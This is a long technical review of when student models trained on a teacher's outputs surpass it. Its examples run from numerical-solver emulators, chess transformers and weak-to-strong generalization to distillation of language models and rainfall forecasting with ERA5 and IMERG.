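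Köhler draws from these cases three conditions for a student to correct its teacher's errors. The student's bias must differ from the structure of the teacher's errors, the training and test conditions must differ, and the teacher must be inaccurate enough for the student to improve on it. When Koehler and Thuerey trained the explicit student on an explicit teacher, the student recovered the teacher's two numbers and had exactly the same errors.

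Training on a wider range of the teacher's output can also remove the gain. Koehler and Thuerey repeated the advection experiment with mixtures of waves and always tested on the wave that fits five times around the loop. When the student was trained only on the longest wave, which fits once, its error was 0.57 times the teacher's. Adding waves two to five raised this ratio to 0.81, training on waves one to seven raised it to 1.00, and training on waves one to twenty raised it to 2.3. The teacher is least accurate on short waves, so including them gave the student more errors to fit.

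The same gain is harder to get in weather forecasting, because emulators such as ACE train on whole atmospheric states, which contain weather systems of every size the grid can represent. Their designers cannot easily keep the sizes that the simulator gets wrong out of the training data.

### Tests on neural networks

A two-number student may be a special case, so Koehler and Thuerey repeated the advection test with neural networks of about 27,000 to 33,000 weights. The networks differ mainly in how they combine information from different places:

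- A ConvNet (convolutional network) applies the same small filter everywhere, so each layer only combines neighbouring cells.
- A dilated ResNet also uses filters, but spaces some of them out to reach further.
- A Fourier neural operator, or FNO, breaks the state into waves and adjusts the longest ones directly.
- A Transformer, the design behind most language models, lets every cell draw on every other cell.

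The first tests were for autoregressive superiority, where the student becomes more accurate than its teacher only later in the rollout. The networks were trained on 300 single steps of the longest wave, on a loop of 100 cells, and tested on waves of the same length. Nearly all the architectures overtook the implicit teacher within the 50-step rollout. They also overtook an explicit teacher run at a CFL number of 0.9, where it is stable and fairly accurate. The scores measured total error, so the objection about height and position does not apply. Each result is the median of 12 training runs with different random starting weights.

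Koehler and Thuerey have a proof for the simple linear students but not for this result, which they attribute to the networks learning a version of the dynamics in which errors build up more slowly. That is plausible, given how differently the five copies of ACE behaved in long rollouts, but it describes the outcome more than it explains why training so often finds a better version instead of a worse one.

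Superiority on unfamiliar states (state-space superiority) was much rarer. The team again trained the networks on the longest wave, but tested them on mixtures of the five longest. Only the ConvNet did about as well as the two-number student. The FNO and the Transformer, whose first layers can already connect distant cells, generalised poorly.

A further experiment suggests why local filters helped. Koehler and Thuerey varied how many cells the ConvNet could reach in each direction. With a reach of one cell, its error was about four times the teacher's. With two cells it matched the teacher, and with four it did best, with an error 0.73 times the teacher's after ten steps. With a reach of 11, its error was 0.82 times the teacher's. The current crosses three cells per step, so a network with a shorter reach cannot get the information it needs. They think that a much longer reach gives the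 network spare capacity to copy the solver's flaws.

FNOs showed a similar pattern when Koehler and Thuerey changed the number of waves the networks could adjust. One wave was too few, two gave the best ratio after ten steps (0.59), and twelve gave 0.88, although the trend in between was uneven. These results are hard to reconcile with the FNO's poor performance in the main test, because the paper describes both tests as using the same set-up. In the follow-up, the ratio starts at 1.0 and falls with each step, which looks more like autoregressive than state-space superiority. It is therefore safer to conclude that too much capacity can reduce the gain than that FNOs cannot achieve it.

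### A shock wave in the wrong place

The advection equation is linear, so each wave evolves independently of the others. The Burgers equation is closer to real fluid flow because the fluid's velocity determines how the velocity pattern itself moves. Fast fluid catches up with slow fluid ahead of it, and the boundary between them steepens into a shock, a sudden jump in velocity.

This makes an implicit time step circular, because the new velocities depend on how far the fluid moves, which depends on the new velocities. Solvers handle this with repeated passes, called Picard iterations. The first pass moves the fluid with the old velocities, and each later pass uses the velocities from the one before, until they barely change. The teacher made one pass per step, while the reference continued until the remaining error was below a small tolerance. One pass is nearly enough while the flow is smooth,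 but not near a shock, so the teacher's shock travels at the wrong speed.

Koehler and Thuerey trained a UNet, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions, on only the first step of each of the teacher's runs, before any shock had formed. In testing, the UNet propagated the shock more accurately than its teacher for several steps. They suggest that it learned a local rule from smooth flow, where the teacher is nearly right, and applied it to the shock. If so, the UNet improved on its teacher in the same way as the Poisson student. The result mixes the two kinds of superiority, because the rollout carries the network into states absent from its training data. Köhler notes that researchers often confuse the two for this reason.

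The team later ran the same test on the other architectures. The table gives the median ratio over 30 training runs:

| Student | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| ConvNet | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| UNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| FNO | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

The ranking depends on the step at which the models are compared. Four students, all but the Transformer, beat the teacher at step 5, but the UNet and the FNO had lost their advantage by step 10. The Transformer never beat the teacher, which contradicts Köhler's statement that autoregressive superiority appeared in every architecture tested.

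The student had less room to improve on a more accurate teacher. The lowest ratio of the UNet's error to its teacher's was 0.85 when the teacher made one pass per step and 0.97 when it made two. With three passes the UNet never beat its teacher, and with four its error was 1.84 times the teacher's by the eighth step. Part of that rise occurs because a more accurate teacher makes the denominator smaller. Even so, the student beat only solvers that had stopped well short of the right answer.

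### When the student learns the error instead

Other researchers found students that absorbed their teacher's numerical errors. In *What You See is Not What You Get*, Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024) studied hybrid models, which calculate some terms of an equation in the usual way and use a neural network for the rest. In their main test, the model had to reproduce a simulation of the Burgers equation. It calculated the fluid's movement in the usual way, and the network had to learn the effect of viscosity, the friction that smooths out differences in velocity.

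The simulation that produced the training data used a simple formula to estimate how steeply the velocity changes from cell to cell. The formula's error acts like extra viscosity, which by a standard estimate is about half the fluid's speed times the width of a cell. In the training run, the speed was 2 and the cells were about 0.063 wide, so by our own arithmetic the extra viscosity was roughly 0.063, about twice the real viscosity of 0.03.

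Mohan and colleagues compared two students that differed only in how they calculated the movement. One used the same simple formula as the teacher, and the other used a sixth-order formula, which is normally more accurate for smooth flows. The sixth-order student did worse, producing unphysical ripples even in the conditions it had trained on. Its error also grew quickly when the fluid started at higher speeds. In the fastest case shown, it broke down completely, while the student with the simple formula still captured the main features.

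Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's numerical error, which was in the training data along with the physics. The student with the matching formula produced the same error in its own calculation, so that part of the error cancelled and its network did not have to learn it. In the other student the error did not cancel, and the network learned it as though it were viscosity. That student fails at higher speeds because the artificial viscosity grows with the speed of the fluid and the real viscosity does not. The team found the same pattern in an equation for tsunami waves near the equator, where the model with the teacher's formula again did better than the one with a more accurate formula.

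They also calculated how quickly a small error would grow in each trained student. In the Burgers test, errors stayed roughly constant from step to step in the matching student but began to grow during the rollout in the other student, even in the training conditions. A developer could use this calculation to detect such growth before testing a model on anything new.

These results do not directly contradict those of Koehler and Thuerey, because the two teams measured different things. Mohan and colleagues tested their students against more simulations of the same kind and reported no scores against a more accurate solution. A student that matches the teacher's formula has an advantage in that test, whether or not it is closer to the true solution. But the other student's ripples and breakdowns would also count as failures against a more accurate solution.

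The two studies together show that a student can differ from its teacher and still fail to improve on it. The two-number student could not copy its teacher's errors across all wavelengths because its form could not represent them. In the hybrid model, the calculated part of the student could not reproduce the teacher's error, but the network beside it could and did. Mohan and colleagues also trained on a single simulation, which gave the network little chance to distinguish an error that depends on speed from a real physical effect. It is unclear how much the network would have benefited from more varied training data.

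These experiments are all far simpler than weather forecasting. They use one-dimensional equations on grids of at most a few hundred cells, and networks thousands of times smaller than ACE. The teachers' errors are also all numerical, so none of these tests shows a student correcting a faulty formula for something like convection. Köhler considers it an open question whether built-in physical biases remain useful in very large networks trained on varied data. If size makes those biases unnecessary, larger students may also become better at copying their teachers' errors.

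### What a language model would need

A language model could gain in this way only if its teacher made a systematic error that the student's architecture or training objective made harder to learn than the right answer. Suppose a teacher model adds numbers of up to six digits correctly but often fails to carry in longer sums. If a student were trained only on the teacher's short sums, its training data would contain very few mistakes. The student could then beat the teacher on long sums if it learned a single rule for addition, much as the Poisson student did on long waves, but it would probably fail on them too if it learned separate shortcuts for each length.

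The choice of training questions would matter as much as the design of the student. If the developers added the teacher's long sums to make the training data more complete, the student would have wrong answers to imitate, and its advantage might disappear, as it did when Koehler and Thuerey added shorter waves. To avoid this, the developers would need to know roughly where the teacher goes wrong. They can calculate that from a solver's formula, but with a language model they would have to check its answers, which is already a form of grounding.

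Common distillation practice probably makes a student less likely to correct its teacher's systematic errors. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the teacher and students were all Transformers trained on large amounts of human text, so many of the same mistakes are probably easy for them to learn. The closest case in the solver experiments is an explicit student trained on an explicit teacher, which gained nothing. Large language models can also memorise exceptions alongside a general rule, so a systematic error in the training data may not be hard for them to copy.

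Koehler and Thuerey, Köhler, and Mohan and colleagues all ran their experiments on simulated equations, so their work provides no evidence that language models correct their teachers' systematic errors. The Transformer's poor results are weak evidence that language models don't, because that network had only about 32,000 weights and, unlike the convolutional networks, had to learn from the data that the two ends of its grid were joined. A direct test would train several kinds of student on one teacher's answers to questions where a known error is rare. It would then compare the students with the teacher on questions where the error is common, scoring both against independently checked answers.

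## How a student can average out random errors or add knowledge of its own

The crude solvers in the previous section made the same error every time they simulated the same wave. Other teachers make mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. A chess player, for example, may overlook a threat in one game and see it in another. A student that learns from many such answers can be more accurate than any one teacher, because varying mistakes tend to cancel out.

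### When a majority beats its members

Suppose several teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 ≈ 0.65

If teachers choose between two answers, are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent errors, the majority of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 per cent. One teacher who answers the same question 101 times gives the same result, as long as the errors are independent from one answer to the next. With more than two possible answers, the most common one can be correct even if teachers are wrong more often than right. For example, the correct answer might get 40 per cent of the votes and three wrong answers 20 per cent each. This doesn't violate the data-processing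 inequality, because a hundred answers with separate errors contain more information about the truth than any one of them.

The gain shrinks or disappears if the errors are correlated. In the table, every teacher is right 60 per cent of the time overall, but in the last three rows there are some questions that most of the teachers get wrong.

| How often each teacher is right | Majority of 101 teachers |
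|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 98% |
| 80% on two thirds of questions, 20% on the rest | 67% |
| 100% on 60% of questions, 0% on the rest | 60% |
| 90% on half of questions, 30% on the rest | 50% |

In the last row, the majority does worse than a single teacher. On the harder half of the questions, a single teacher is right 30 per cent of the time, but the majority is almost always wrong.

Averages of numbers behave in a similar way. If each of n forecasts has a typical error σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

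σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasts are typically off by 2 degrees and their errors are independent, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to 0.2 degrees. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the error only falls to about 1.4 degrees, and adding more forecasts hardly helps.

### How a network takes a vote

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or move. A model that only imitates many people can't beat the best of them (see the section on exceeding a teacher). To do so, it has to favour the common answers more than those people did.

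The usual way to do this is to lower the sampling temperature, τ. The sampling program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a chess model gives the best move a probability of 40 per cent and three worse moves 30, 20 and 10 per cent. It plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 53 per cent at 0.5 and 95 per cent at 0.1. At very low temperatures the model almost always plays the most common move, as in a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low enough temperature achieves transcendence exactly when the most common answers score higher than the best expert does.

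The vote can also combine specialists. Suppose five experts answer questions with four options, and each expert is always right in one of five fields and guesses at random in the others. Each expert alone is right 40 per cent of the time. On any question, the right answer gets the specialist's vote plus, on average, a quarter of the other four votes, which makes 40 per cent of the total, while each wrong answer gets 20 per cent. A low-temperature model picks the most common answer, so it is right every time. This works only if the other experts' errors are random, because if they shared a popular misconception, they would outvote the specialist.

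### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games from Lichess, a free online chess site. They trained transformers with 50 million weights on games between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data didn't include board positions or the rules, and only the result of each game indicated which moves were good.

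To rate each model, the team had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached roughly 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither exceeded the maximum rating of the players it was trained on, as the proof about imitation predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them at any temperature.

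To find where the gain came from, the team also analyzed 100 games that the 1000 model played against Stockfish's lowest level. At each position, they compared the move it made at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low-temperature moves raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average. The difference was small in most positions, but in a few the chance rose by more than 5 points. This would be expected if weak players mostly play sensibly but sometimes blunder, each in different positions.

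Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its training games were less diverse. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. To check, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500.

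This evidence is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. Less variety could mean that stronger players share the same misconceptions, which would stop a vote from helping, or that they agree more often on good moves. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Both successful models ended up near 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this size playing without a board. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

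The same paper reports that lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the idea that low temperature removes noise, but the test did not compare the models with the people whose writing they learned from. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. The chess models more consistently played good moves that were already common in the data.

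### Why average weather looks blurred

An emulator trained on squared error averages the possible outcomes rather than choosing the most common one. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances, and the emulator's input lacks the detail that would show which. In its training data, similar starting states led to rain in each town half the time. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 10 mm in each town. A simulator run produces one definite storm, which in this example is in the right town half the time.

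| | Simulator | Emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 20 mm in one town, none in the other | 10 mm in each town |
| Mean squared error | 200 | 100 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| Chance of forecasting 20 mm in the right town | 50% | 0% |

The emulator's squared error is half the simulator's, but their absolute errors are equal. If flood warnings are given for heavy rain, the emulator never gives one, because it never forecasts heavy rain. Its map shows drizzle over a wide area, which neither town will get. This blurring gets worse in a rollout if the emulator has to make its next forecast from a smoothed state unlike any real weather.

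The average is still useful to someone who needs the expected rainfall in each town. But a forecaster can also obtain it by running the simulator many times from slightly different starting states. Let σ² be the variance of the possible outcomes, and suppose each run varies as much as the real weather does. The average of N independent runs then has a mean squared error of

σ² × (1 + 1/N)

An emulator that predicts the exact average has an error of σ². That is half the error of a single run, as in the earlier temperature example, but only 2 per cent below the error of a 50-run average. Most of the emulator's improvement over a single run therefore comes from averaging. A fairer test would compare averages with averages and check separately whether each system produces realistic storms.

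The average of two storm tracks may be a track that no storm would follow. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because the most common move is always one that somebody played.

### Labels from a weaker teacher

A vote can recover only the teachers' combined knowledge. A student may also have knowledge of its own, from earlier training or a better ability to learn. In weak-to-strong generalization, a more capable student is trained on a weaker teacher's answers and becomes more accurate than that teacher.

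Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea of weak-to-strong generalization in 2023. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes their experiment. The OpenAI team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a task with correct labels. They then had it label new examples and trained GPT-4 on those labels. In some settings, GPT-4 became more accurate than GPT-2, although it had only GPT-2's imperfect labels to learn the task from. The experiment was a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

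GPT-4 could already understand the text before it saw any labels, so it may mainly have learned from them which question to answer. Suppose a weak model sorts film reviews by words such as "excellent" and "boring", and misjudges sarcastic ones. A stronger model trained on its labels can learn that the task is to separate praise from criticism, then apply its own understanding of sarcasm. Moniri and Hassani prove a version of this for small two-layer networks. Their target has an easy part specific to the task and a hard part common to many tasks. The student learns the easy part from the teacher and keeps the hard part from its earlier training, even if the teacher never learned that part.

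A student can also outperform its teacher without earlier training. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies an artificial image task with easy and hard clues, which it compares to a dog's face and tail. The teacher is a linear network that can use only the easy clue, so it does no better than chance on images with only the hard one. The student is a nonlinear network that can use both. When an image shows both face and tail, the teacher labels it correctly from the face, and the student can learn from that label to recognize the tail too. It can then classify images that show only a tail.

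This works only if enough of the training images contain both clues and training stops in time. With plenty of data, the student trained by Oh and colleagues reached almost no error on new images while its answers still differed from some of the teacher's labels. When they kept training until it matched every label, its error rose almost to the teacher's level. With little data, the student partly memorised irrelevant details, which was harmless or harmful depending on the number of training images.

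### How large the gain can be

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the size of the gain in an idealised case. The networks have a first layer with random, fixed weights, so training only adjusts how the units in that layer combine to give the output. The teacher learns from unlimited correct data, and its only errors come from having too few units. The student has infinitely many units but learns only from the teacher's outputs.

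Training picks up simple patterns before complicated ones. After a training time t, the student has learned this fraction of each pattern in the teacher's outputs:

1 − e^(−ψt)

Here ψ is large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones. If the right answer is a simple pattern and the teacher's errors consist mostly of complicated ones, there is a time when the student has learned nearly all of the right answer and few of the errors. If training stops then,

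student error ≈ (teacher error)²

Both errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that a network whose output is always zero has an error of 1. The formula leaves out constant factors. With 100 inputs, a teacher with 1,000 units and a target that is a plain weighted sum of the inputs, the teacher's error is around 0.1 and the student's is around 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette also show that the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's, whatever the target and whenever training stops.

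The squared error depends on several conditions:

- The number of inputs must be very large.
- The target must have a single level of complexity, and the teacher must be wide enough to learn it. If the target mixes simple and complicated patterns, the best stopping times for them can conflict, and the gain may be smaller.
- The calculation treats the random units as if they followed a Gaussian distribution. Oliveira and Paquette haven't proved that this is accurate for the networks they study, although their simulations match it closely.

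It is also hard to know when to stop training. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error becomes equal to the teacher's. The formula for the best stopping time uses the complexity of the target and the size of the teacher's error, and a developer can't determine either from the teacher's outputs alone. In practice, the developer would probably have to test the student against a few correct answers during training. So even a student that trains only on its teacher's labels may need some outside check to exceed the teacher.

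### Learning from a copy of itself

In self-distillation, the student has the same design as its teacher and trains on the teacher's outputs in place of the original data. It has no more capacity or knowledge than the teacher, so any gain must come from the training process. In 2020, Hossein Mobahi, Mehrdad Farajtabar and Peter Bartlett showed, for a family of regression methods, that each round adds regularization, or pressure towards simpler solutions. A few rounds can remove noise that the teacher fitted by mistake, but too many also remove real patterns.

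A simplified calculation shows both effects. Suppose the training data contain a true pattern of size 1 and noise of size 0.6. The true pattern is simple, so each fit keeps 95 per cent of it. The noise is complicated, so each fit keeps only half of it. After k fits, the squared error is

(1 − 0.95ᵏ)² + (0.6 × 0.5ᵏ)²

| Fit | True pattern kept | Noise remaining | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the teacher) | 95% | 0.30 | 0.093 |
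| 2 | 90% | 0.15 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.075 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.002 | 0.113 |

The third fit is the most accurate, with just over a quarter of the teacher's squared error. By then most of the noise has gone, so later rounds mainly shrink the true pattern, and the eighth fit is less accurate than the teacher. A later section covers other ways that repeated training on model output can go wrong.

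The students in this example improve on the teacher only because it kept too much noise. Moniri and Hassani prove a similar condition for ridge regression, a method that predicts a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, a student trained on the teacher's outputs by the same method can't do better. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the student can make up for it with a suitable penalty of its own, though not always when it has fewer examples than inputs. In this setting, a properly tuned teacher would make the student unnecessary.

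However, Moniri and Hassani show that a student that penalises some weights more than others, in a way that suits the task, can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher. The gain comes from inductive bias, as it did for the solvers in the previous section.

### Students that also see the right answers

In many distillation experiments, the student learns from correct answers as well as from the teacher, so if it beats the teacher, the correct answers may be part of the reason. For example, in a particle physics study, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small networks to recognise sprays of particles, called jets, that come from top quarks. In the loss, they gave a weight of 0.7 to matching the teacher's probabilities and 0.3 to matching the true labels.

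Their weakest teacher was a network called ParT, and all five students trained with its help became more accurate than it. Two of the five designs had already beaten ParT when trained on the true labels alone, so they didn't need distillation to exceed it. The plain Transformer is more informative. The table shows how often each network scored a background jet above a top-quark jet in random pairs of the two.

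| Network | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained on true labels only | 1.49% |
| ParT, the teacher | 1.43% |
| Transformer trained on true labels and ParT's outputs | 1.38% |

The combination was more accurate than either source alone, much as a weather analysis can be more accurate than both the forecast and the thermometer reading it combines. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the true labels and a regularising effect of the teacher's probabilities. The experiment doesn't show how accurate a student trained only on ParT's outputs would have been.

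Stronger teachers almost always produced better students in this study. Students of the strongest teacher had the highest accuracy for four of the five designs, and the fifth was nearly a tie, but none of them beat their teacher. The students also copied mistakes that only their own teacher made, so the true labels did not fully correct what they learned from it.

### When the strongest teacher is not the best one

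Two 2026 studies of language models found that a more accurate teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared nine teachers on three sets of mathematics problems. They kept only the problems that all nine had solved correctly, then trained students of three sizes on each teacher's solutions, so every training solution was correct and the teachers differed only in how they wrote it.

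The design leaves out one advantage of a strong teacher, its ability to solve problems that weaker teachers can't. On the hardest of the three sets, only 11,258 of 39,315 problems remained after the filter. So the result shows that a student can learn better from some correct solutions than from others, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant in choosing a teacher.

Hu and colleagues then chose solutions to suit the student. They gathered correct solutions from 30 teachers and estimated how much training on each one would change the student. The estimate combines how improbable the words are under the student model with how similar the model's internal representations of them are. For each problem, they sorted the solutions into five groups by this estimate and picked one at random from the lowest group. They trained the student on these picks, then repeated the process twice with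 the updated student.

With a student of 7 billion weights, this method averaged 60.3 per cent over six tests, compared with 56.8 per cent for the best alternative. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same student scored from 20 to 89 per cent depending on how the team had selected its training solutions, all of which were correct. This wide range suggests that some selections damaged skills the student already had. The main results compare the selection methods with one another and not with the student before training, so it is hard to tell how much even the best method added.

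The second study, *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model can learn rules and facts from a long document and apply them. The team rewrote public documents, changing names and numbers so that a teacher could not answer from memory. Three teachers answered the same questions about the documents, and the team trained a separate copy of the same student on each teacher's reasoning and answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on CL-bench, a test of this skill. Before training, the student solved 13.7%.

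| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning length | Student's reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 tokens | 2,936 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 tokens | 7,626 tokens |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 tokens | 4,109 tokens |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, but its student did no better than the weakest teacher's student. Wu and colleagues think the students copied how long their teachers reasoned without gaining the ability to reason as efficiently. Kimi-K3 can solve a hard task in few steps, while a smaller model that uses equally few steps misses things. In one example, both the Kimi-K3 and Qwen teachers followed an instruction to deflect personal questions, but Kimi-K3's student reasoned only briefly and overlooked it. The student of the wordier Qwen teacher went through the instructions one by one and caught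 it. Reasoning length is a plausible explanation, but with only three teachers, other differences in style could also account for the result.

The results may differ from those in jet tagging because the students had to copy different things. A jet tagger outputs one probability, and a more accurate probability is a better target for any student that can reproduce it. A language model's answer also contains a method, and the method that works best for a very large model may be too hard for a small one.

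None of the three students beat its teacher on CL-bench after learning from the teacher's answers alone. Wu and colleagues then trained two of them further with reinforcement learning, in which the student answered the questions itself and another model scored each attempt against a list of requirements taken from the document. The student of GLM-5.2 rose from 19.8 to 24.5, above its teacher's 20.9, and the student of Qwen3.8-2.4T from 22.8 to 24.6, slightly above its teacher's 23.9. GLM-5.2 had also written the lists of requirements, so its student surpassed it without a stronger teacher's answers. Checking an answer against a list is probably easier than writing a good answer, which would explain how a student can score higher with a teacher's checks than with its examples alone.

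## What students inherit from their teachers, and what observations correct

The leading weather emulators learn mostly from ERA5, in which observations have already corrected the simulator's forecasts. *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) traces this line of work to 2022, when Ryan Keisler showed that a forecasting model could learn from ECMWF's reanalysis. Later that year Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, also trained on reanalysis, which appeared comparable in accuracy to the best physics-based systems.

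GraphCast is often cited as a student that caught up with the simulator behind its training data, but that simulator was not its teacher.

### Beating the simulator without exceeding the teacher

A simplified example shows how much the corrections can matter. Suppose the real temperature somewhere stays constant, but the simulator cools the air by 0.05 degrees too much in every six-hour forecast. Over ten days, or 40 steps, its forecast drifts 2 degrees too cold. During assimilation, observations pull each short forecast back towards the real temperature before the next one starts. If the observations carry a weight w, the error in the analyses settles at

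0.05 × (1 − w) / w

The student trains on pairs of successive analyses. Because the error in these analyses is now constant, their temperature no longer changes, and the student correctly learns that temperature stays constant. The table compares a place where observations carry 69 per cent of the weight, as in the St Andrews example, with one where they carry 5 per cent.

| Degrees too cold | Many observations | Few observations |
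|---|---|---|
| Analyses used for training | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Simulator's ten-day forecast | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| Student's ten-day forecast | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Student's forecast, scored against the analyses | 0 | 0 |

The student is much more accurate than the simulator in both places, but it has exactly the same error as its teacher, the assimilation system. Observations stopped the drift before training began. The student also inherits any error the observations did not correct, and a test against the analyses would not reveal that error.

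Real reanalyses contain both kinds of information. *Learning from nature* (Lean, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) notes that emulators absorb the physical relationships the simulator used to fill the gaps between observations. According to ECMWF slides from 2026, models trained on reanalysis learn to reduce the simulator's errors, but only models that learn from observations might also reduce errors in the starting state. The slides cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that a better forecasting model could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better starting states could extend them by four or five.

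GraphCast's success is therefore weak evidence about learning from purely synthetic data. The closest equivalent among language models would be a student model trained on another model's solutions after an expert had corrected them. If the student outperformed the other model, much of the improvement would be due to the expert's corrections.

### Changing the source of the rainfall

Rainfall is one of ERA5's weaker variables, because it depends heavily on the simulator's formulas for convection and clouds. In the tropics, ERA5 shows rain about twice as often as several satellite products do, and at the wrong time of day. It also underestimates the rain from large clusters of tropical storms by 25 to 34 per cent. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) collected these findings and tested whether an emulator would avoid the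 errors if it learned rainfall from another source.

Laxmi is a weather model based on AIFS-CRPS, a version of ECMWF's learned forecasting system AIFS that produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts showing the range of possible weather. It keeps the network design, the loss function and the main atmospheric variables from ERA5, but replaces ERA5's rainfall with IMERG, a NASA product that estimates rainfall from satellite measurements. It also leaves out ERA5's snowfall, surface runoff and convective rainfall, which might have conflicted with the new data.

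The loss function, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), is important here because blurring is another cause of excess drizzle. For an ensemble it is roughly

CRPS = average distance of the forecasts from the observation − ½ × average distance between the forecasts

Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, a storm will drop 20 mm on one of two towns. An emulator that always forecasts 10 mm in each town has a CRPS of 10. A large ensemble in which half the forecasts put 20 mm on one town and half put it on the other has a CRPS of 5. An ensemble of distinct storms therefore scores better than a forecast of lighter rain everywhere. AIFS-CRPS and Laxmi both train on a version of this score, so the choice of loss function cannot explain the difference between them.

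Schmitt and colleagues scored 94 ensemble forecasts from 2024 against IMERG. For rainfall over the first day, Laxmi's CRPS was 19.3 per cent lower than that of AIFS-CRPS and 20.1 per cent lower than that of the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), ECMWF's physics-based simulator. Its advantage over AIFS-CRPS shrank to 3.4 per cent by day ten. Laxmi also cut the overprediction of drizzle (less than 3 mm a day) by 33 per cent.

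For heavy rain, the team used the Brier score, the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). The Brier skill score measures the improvement over a forecast based only on past rainfall at that time of year. For rain in the heaviest 5 per cent, Laxmi's skill score was 57 per cent higher than AIFS-CRPS's. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a rise from, say, 0.20 to 0.31.

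The physics-based simulator still did better on extreme precipitation. The table shows how often each system forecast very wet days, as a share of how often IMERG recorded them.

| Rain in a day | Laxmi | IFS |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 mm | 68% | about 30% |
| Over 100 mm | 38% | 17% |
| Over 300 mm | 0% | about 10% |

These figures are counts of wet days and don't show whether the rain was forecast in the right place. A separate test measured this for ten tropical storms that reached India. For totals of 150 mm, Laxmi gave the best forecast for seven storms, IFS for two and AIFS-CRPS for one. At 250 mm, Laxmi and IFS were each best for five. For rain up to moderately heavy intensity, Laxmi detected more of the affected area without more false alarms, so it had learned more than just to forecast extra rain everywhere.

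Days with over 300 mm of rain are so rare that Laxmi's training data probably included few of them. Another likely reason is that its two teachers sometimes don't match. ERA5 may place a storm slightly away from where the satellites recorded it, so nearly identical atmospheric states can be paired with heavy rain in one training example and little in another. Schmitt and colleagues list this mismatch as something to fix in future work on heavy rain.

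The rainfall data weren't the only difference between the two models. Laxmi trained on ERA5's atmospheric data from 2000 to 2023, while AIFS-CRPS trained on ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses from 2016 to 2023 (Lang et al., 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*). But the drizzle and the missing heavy rain both changed in the direction expected from the differences between ERA5 and IMERG, so the new rainfall data are the most likely cause.

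### When the new teacher is also the examiner

The team trained Laxmi's rainfall predictions on IMERG data and also scored them against IMERG. They tested on later years, so Laxmi could not have memorised the answers, but copying IMERG's errors would still improve its scores, just as copying FV3GFS's errors would improve ACE's.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, call this an unfair advantage for learned models, because physics-based models weren't designed to reproduce a particular dataset. The advantage usually goes to models trained on ERA5. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, for example, used ERA5 as the reference for comparing learned climate models that had all been trained on it. They acknowledge that observations only poorly constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its long-term trends.

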